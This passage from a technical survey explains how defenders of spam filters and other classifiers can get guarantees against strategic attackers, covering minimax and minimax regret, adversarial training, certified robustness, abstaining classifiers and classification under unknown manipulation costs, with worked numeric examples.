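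### Assumptions about the attacker

The guarantees do not require common knowledge, but most of them still assume a good deal about how the attacker behaves.

| Method | Assumption about the attacker | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | He acts before he sees the setting drawn | The loss of every setting |
| EXP3 in batches | He remembers a limited number of rounds | Her own loss |
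| Balcan and colleagues | He is of a known type, sees her probabilities and best responds | His type, or only his attack |
| Dong and colleagues | He best responds, and his costs rise faster than distance | The edited message and its true label |
| Chen, Liu and Podimata | He best responds in each round, within a known distance δ | The edited message and its true label |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | He maximises his payoffs, discounted at a rate she usually has to know | His attack |
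| Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang | He best responds to calibrated forecasts | His action |

The assumption that attackers make exact best responses lets a defender calculate the results of defences it hasn't tried. EXP3 doesn't need this assumption because it tries every setting. Against the erratic attacker with c = 0.55 and λ = 10, it would learn that the lenient setting loses 0.589 and the strict one 0.523, without estimating c or λ. Balcan and colleagues' method could go wrong in the three-type example, because a careless attacker who disguises by mistake would look like one for whom disguise is easy. Dong and colleagues list imperfect attackers as an open problem. Trying every setting is practical only when there are few of them, and a filter that either uses or ignores each of 54 words has about 18 quadrillion versions.

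A defender can also have low regret and still have a high loss. If c is below 0.4, a defender with no Stackelberg regret still loses 0.85 per round, because no setting does better. If attackers change over time, the best fixed setting may do much worse than a setting that is adjusted as they change.

The length of a round also matters, because Stackelberg regret makes sense only if the attacker has time to notice a new defence and respond to it. Partly for this reason, Balcan and colleagues recommend a variant of their method that keeps the same strategy for long periods. If spammers take a day to adapt, 10,000 rounds take about 27 years, and a defender who can't wait that long needs a guarantee that holds from the first attack.

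## Guarantees against a set of possible attackers

A defender who needs protection from the first attack onward can list the attackers she considers possible and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case loss against them. This list, called an uncertainty set, may cover the attacker's possible costs, beliefs or changes to the input. Unlike adversarial risk analysis, this approach assigns them no probabilities. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the defender, but only if the real attacker is in the set.

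### Minimax

Under the minimax rule, the defender picks the defence d that minimises the largest loss ℓ(d, a) over all attacks a in the set. The rule works best in zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the lowest expected loss that one side can guarantee by randomising equals the highest that the other side can force. The defender can work out her strategy from the payoffs alone, without Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions about rationality or conjectures. If the attacker makes mistakes, the defender's expected loss is still no more than the guaranteed amount.

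The rule also gives a guarantee in other games, but the guarantee is often weak because it covers even attacks that would hurt the attacker. In the filter example, the guarantee depends on which attackers the defender can rule out.

| What she knows | Best setting | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the attacker | Strict | 0.85 |
| c is above 0.4, and he sees the filter | Strict | 0.45 |
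| c is above 0.4, but he can't see the filter | Strict | 0.85 |
| c is above 0.5 | Lenient | 0.40 |

The last three rows assume that the attacker acts on his own payoffs. In the third row, an attacker with c = 0.45 may wrongly think that the filter is lenient and so disguise his message. Only a cost above 0.5 rules out disguise regardless of what he believes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the minimax rule to a classifier's parameters θ. The defender tries to

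minimise the average, over the training examples (x, y), of the largest ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) among all δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of changes she allows the attacker. For images, Δ often contains every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on attacked examples in 2015, and Aleksander Mądry and colleagues gave the method this minimax form in 2018. At each step, the computer searches for a harmful change to each example by following the gradient, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed examples. A search with ten gradient steps makes training about eleven times as expensive.

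The search may miss the worst change, so the trained classifier has no guarantee even on its training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, point out that nobody had yet proved that adversarial training protects against future attacks on new examples, even attacks by the program used in training. They cite a 2018 finding that it often failed to do so for deep networks. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, cite other studies in which adversarial training increased overfitting or lowered accuracy on clean data.

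Some defences prove that a prediction is safe from small changes to the input. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and each noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, no change to the input shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.64.

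Even a proof of robustness covers only the changes in the assumed set. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who post explicit images for advertising and phishing. To get past detectors, they used conspicuous tricks such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture, which a set limited to small pixel changes would not include. In recent evaluations, attackers who adapted to the defence broke most of the published defences tested.

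### Robust games and minimax regret

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas brought uncertainty sets into equilibrium analysis in 2006. In their robust games, each player knows only a set of possible payoffs and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff, given the others' strategies. They proved that such a game has an equilibrium if it is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded.

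Suppose that the attacker's cost c is either 0.45 or 0.55, and the two sides choose simultaneously. The high-cost attacker never disguises his message, so the defender does worst against the low-cost attacker. In the robust equilibrium, she is lenient half the time, the low-cost attacker disguises his message half the time, and her worst-case expected loss is 0.65. In the Bayesian game, she would always be lenient if the low-cost attacker had a probability below 0.5.

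The robust game still relies on common knowledge, though it needs no common prior. Aghassi and Bertsimas assume it is common knowledge which payoffs are possible and that every player judges strategies by their worst case. If the low-cost attacker instead thought that the defender was averaging over a prior that made him unlikely, he would expect a lenient filter and always disguise his message, and the defender would lose 0.875.

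Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a less pessimistic rule. A defence's regret against an attacker is its loss minus the loss of the best defence against that attacker. The defender picks the defence whose largest regret across the possible attackers is smallest. She calculates this regret before any attack, unlike external regret.

Suppose the attacker sees the filter, and the defender assigns 95% probability to c being above 0.5 and 5% to c being between 0.4 and 0.5.

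| Rule | Lenient | Strict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.425 | 0.45 | Lenient |
| Largest loss | 0.90 | 0.45 | Strict |
| Largest regret | 0.45 | 0.05 | Strict |

The strict setting adds an unnecessary 0.05 to her loss if c is above 0.5, and the lenient setting adds an unnecessary 0.45 if c is lower. Neither worst-case rule takes into account how likely these errors are, so both would select the strict setting even if she gave the lower values of c a probability of one in a thousand. That would be too cautious if she had good evidence for the probability. But if her 5% is a guess that could as easily have been 15%, the strict setting is easier to defend, because at 15% the lenient setting has an expected loss of 0.475.

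The two worst-case rules can also lead to different choices. Suppose that strictness adds 0.38 to the loss instead of 0.35, and that c is either below 0.4 or above 0.5. The largest loss is 0.88 with the strict setting and 0.90 with the lenient one, so the strict setting is the minimax choice. But strictness lowers the loss by only 0.02 if the attacker disguises his message and raises it by 0.08 if he doesn't, so the lenient setting is the minimax regret choice.

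A defender who uses either rule still has to decide which attackers belong in the set. In the 95% example, if she leaves out costs below 0.5 because they seem unlikely, all three rules favour leniency and she may lose 0.90. The choice of set therefore partly substitutes for the probabilities used in adversarial risk analysis, but it is cruder because each attacker is either included or excluded.

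### Learning from an attack program

Some sets of attacks are hard to write down, such as all the edits that leave an advertisement readable. Montasser and colleagues assume that the defender cannot describe the set but can consult a program that produces attacks. Their bounds depend on the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force.

If a filter has 54 word weights, each stored as 10 binary digits, there are 2⁵⁴⁰ possible filters. Suppose one of them is always right, and a learner predicts by majority vote among the filters that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake the learner makes eliminates at least half of the remaining filters, so the learner makes at most 540 mistakes, and L is at most 540.

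In the most favourable case, the attack program is perfect. Given a filter and a message, it either finds a change that fools the filter or certifies that none exists. The simplest algorithm works as follows:

1. The defender asks the program to attack her current filter on each training message in turn.
2. Whenever an attack succeeds, she gives the changed message and its true label to the learner, which updates the filter.
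3. She stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds.

There are at most L updates, so the process ends. To get an error rate of at most ε under attack, with probability 1 − δ, she needs a number of messages that grows as

(L + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

and at most L times as many queries to the program. With L = 540, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is about 11,000 messages and 5.9 million queries. The proof uses the fact that at most 540 messages caused updates. The final filter depends only on these, yet it withstands every attack on thousands of others, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

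Montasser and colleagues also give an algorithm whose sample size doesn't depend on L. It depends on the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class of filters can label in every possible way) and on a related number called the dual VC dimension. But the number of queries grows exponentially with these dimensions. If both are 3, it is roughly 2⁸¹ times L, or more than 10²⁴ queries.

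In this model, no algorithm can robustly learn a class of filters unless the class's Littlestone dimension, L, is finite. Even for filters with a single real-valued threshold, L is infinite, because an opponent can keep halving the range where the right threshold might lie. Storing the weights with limited precision makes L finite. Each extra digit raises the bound on the number of queries for both algorithms, but only the simple algorithm needs more messages.

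These results assume that some filter in the class withstands every allowed attack. Without this assumption, the simplest guarantee is an error rate of at most twice the best possible rate, plus ε. If the best filter errs on 10% of messages under attack, the defender is guaranteed only that the error rate will be at most about 20%.

Real attack programs are imperfect, but the defender can still keep testing and updating until a filter survives enough attacks in a row, about 218 in this example. This guarantees protection only against that program, not a better one. If she can keep updating after release, she gets a guarantee against any attacker. Each successful attack is one of the learner's mistakes, so there can be at most 540, even if the attacker changes his methods. This guarantee requires that she learn the true label after each successful attack and that one of the 2⁵⁴⁰ filters she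 considers be correct. She also can't run the majority vote in practice, because no computer can keep track of that many filters.

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies people who can each change their features up to some distance, which varies by person and is unknown to the learner. Chen, Liu and Podimata had assumed a known limit. Shao and colleagues bound the number of mistakes and the number of examples needed, and the bounds depend on what the learner observes. Suppose a classifier accepts scores of 0.50 or more, and an applicant arrives with exactly 0.50. If the learner also sees an original score of 0.35, it can conclude that the applicant can move by at least 0.15. If it sees only the final score, it can't tell whether the applicant changed anything.

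### Arbitrary inputs and the option to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues put no limit on how the attacker changes his inputs. No classifier that has to answer every time can be reliable against such an attacker, because he can endlessly repeat any mistake he finds. Their classifier may therefore abstain, and it receives a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to abstain on.

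The defender first trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the training data, chooses n test inputs. The Rejectron algorithm then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Rejectron rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

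The class is assumed to contain the true labelling rule, which agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs. If h were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. So when the search stops, h makes few errors on the remaining test inputs. Few ordinary inputs are rejected, because each rejected region contains few training inputs.

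For a class with VC dimension d, given n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate on test inputs plus the rejection rate on ordinary inputs is of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. No method can do better in general. A linear filter with 54 words and a threshold has d = 55, so the defender needs about 22,000 training messages and as many test messages to bring the sum down to 0.05. Without an attacker, an error rate of 0.05 would take about 1,100 training messages.

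The guarantee doesn't limit how many test inputs the classifier rejects. If 30% of incoming mail is of a new kind and the rejection rate on ordinary mail is 5%, the classifier may reject up to 35% of all mail. A mail service could hold these messages for review, but only if it has enough reviewers and its users can wait. Noisy labels also weaken the guarantee. If even the best classifier in the class errs on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a sum below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

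Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. In one test, the attacker found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them many times. In another, the training set had only lower-case letters, but the test set included capitals. One variant of the method needs no training labels. Its simplest version was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were adversarial or capital letters. Goldwasser and colleagues present these tests as a proof of concept.

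### One classifier for every plausible cost

Governments and colleges often cannot try out a series of rules. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a learner that must commit to one linear classifier without knowing what it costs people to change their features.

They first show that guessing the cost can fail badly. For any two different costs, they construct a population in which each cost has its own perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one cost can be no better than a coin toss under the other. (The same cost appears twice in the last clause of the printed theorem, which must be a misprint.) This population is a worst case, so they also study a milder one in which scores follow a normal distribution.

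Suppose that a college has equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants. Qualified applicants score 1 on average and unqualified ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Everyone can raise their score by up to m, and does so only if it gets them accepted. If the college knows m, it sets the acceptance threshold at m. It then accepts exactly the applicants whose original score was at least zero, and misclassifies 2.3% of all applicants, the same share as if nobody had changed their score.

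| Error in the estimate of m | Share of applicants misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 25.0% |

Overestimating m is as harmful as underestimating it. Qualified applicants also need to raise their scores to clear the bar, so a bar that is too high shuts them out. If the college knows only that m is between 0.5 and 1.5, a bar of 1.5 guards against the greatest possible manipulation but may misclassify 25% of applicants. The minimax choice is a bar of 1, which misclassifies at most 8%.

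When there are many features, errors in estimating the cost of changing the easiest one matter most. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, the distance a person can move along a feature is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the cost parameter for that feature. Estimating λ as 0.04 when it is 0.01 halves the predicted distance, from 10 to 5. The same error of 0.03 when λ is 1 changes the prediction by less than 2%.

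Their solution starts from a range of possible costs for each feature. If k is the most that a person can raise their score under a given cost, the loss on an example with features x and label y (1 or −1) is

max(0, 1 − y(β·x + k)),

where β stands for the classifier's weights. The learner minimises the average of this loss under the worst cost in the set. Finding that cost is quick, because the cost affects the loss only through the single number k. The loss isn't convex in β, but adding a small penalty proportional to k makes it so, and standard methods then approach the minimax solution. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many steps.

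With n examples, the true error rate under every cost in the set exceeds the average training loss by at most

(B(4X + u) + 3√ln(1/δ)) / √n,

with probability 1 − δ. Here X limits the size of the features, B limits how sensitive the classifier is to changes, and u limits how far people can move. If all three are 1 and δ is 0.01, the excess falls to 0.05 at about 52,000 examples. The guarantee also survives changes in the true cost, as long as it stays within the set. But a wide set can make the worst-case loss so large that the guarantee is useless, and the model still assumes that people see the classifier and respond to it optimally.

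### Users who cannot see the classifier

Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues showed in 2021 that keeping a classifier secret to prevent gaming can make it less accurate. In their model, users estimate the classifier from examples, as college applicants might do from the results of their friends' applications. The "price of opacity" is the error rate with a secret classifier minus the error rate with a published one.

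In the college example, let m and the bar both be 1. If applicants think the bar is 1.5, those with scores between 0 and 0.5 don't try to reach it, although they could have passed, and the error rate rises from 2.3% to 8%. If they think it is 0.5, they stop too early, so only those whose original score was at least 1 pass, and the error rate is 25%. The college assumed that applicants would respond correctly to the bar, but secrecy prevented them from doing so.

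In 2024, Lee Cohen and colleagues studied a learner that publishes true but incomplete information about its classifier. They found that this can improve accuracy, even though it also makes the classifier easier to game. Their model assumes that users share a common prior over the possible classifiers, an assumption that models with uncertainty sets avoid. Both results matter most where the learner wants some users to succeed. A mail service has less reason to worry about spammers who misjudge its filter, although it may lose mail from legitimate senders who misjudge it.

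### The price of caution

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) extends Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter. The defender's problem has the same form, but the attacker now chooses how often each word appears in his messages. He may have several equally good choices, and the defender prepares for the one that hurts her most. The uncertainty set is narrow because she knows his aims and is unsure only which of these choices he will make. The problem is still hard to solve, and the method looks for points that satisfy necessary conditions for a solution, which may not be optimal.

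Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and tested them on later years. They did the same with about 3.2 million genuine and fake reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. On email, their filter was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 but better in later years. It beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter in every year from 2003 for at least one amount of added simulated spam. On reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's filter was better from 2004 to 2006, and Benfield and colleagues' filter was better from 2012 to 2014 whatever amount of simulated data was added.

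Adding simulated spam equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training set worked best, and adding 25% was worst in nearly every year. Simulating too powerful an attacker therefore made the filter worse against real attackers. The results also depended heavily on where the search started. "At least one choice" is a generous standard, because a defender must choose the amount and the starting point before seeing the later mail.

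Campi and colleagues measure how a larger set of possible attackers affects the probability of failure, without extra test data. Their models predict a range for a number instead of a label. Around each data point, the user draws a region of possible manipulations, and the model fails if any part of the region falls outside the predicted range. They count the training points on which the model fails, plus those that lie on the edge of the range or have a simulated manipulation there. This count gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure at a new point, whatever distribution the data come from.

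They applied the method to 1,350 measurements from NASA test flights of a scale-model aircraft. The regions reflected differences between flights rather than malicious changes. The ordinary model had a failure probability between 4.8% and 12.0%, with 99.99% confidence. A model trained on manipulated points had an 18% wider range and a failure probability between 0.2% and 2.9%. On four other flights, 1.9% of the measurements fell outside the ordinary model's range and 0.3% fell outside the wider one.

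Further caution brings smaller gains. In a simulated example with 500 points, making the range 13% wider cut the upper bound on failure from 11% to 5.5%, but making it a further 8% wider reduced the bound only to 4.4%. The user can repeat the calculation for weaker and stronger attackers without retraining the model. However, the bounds assume that the attacker alters points drawn from the same population as the training data, so they would not limit the failures caused by a spammer who finds one message that gets through and sends it a million times.
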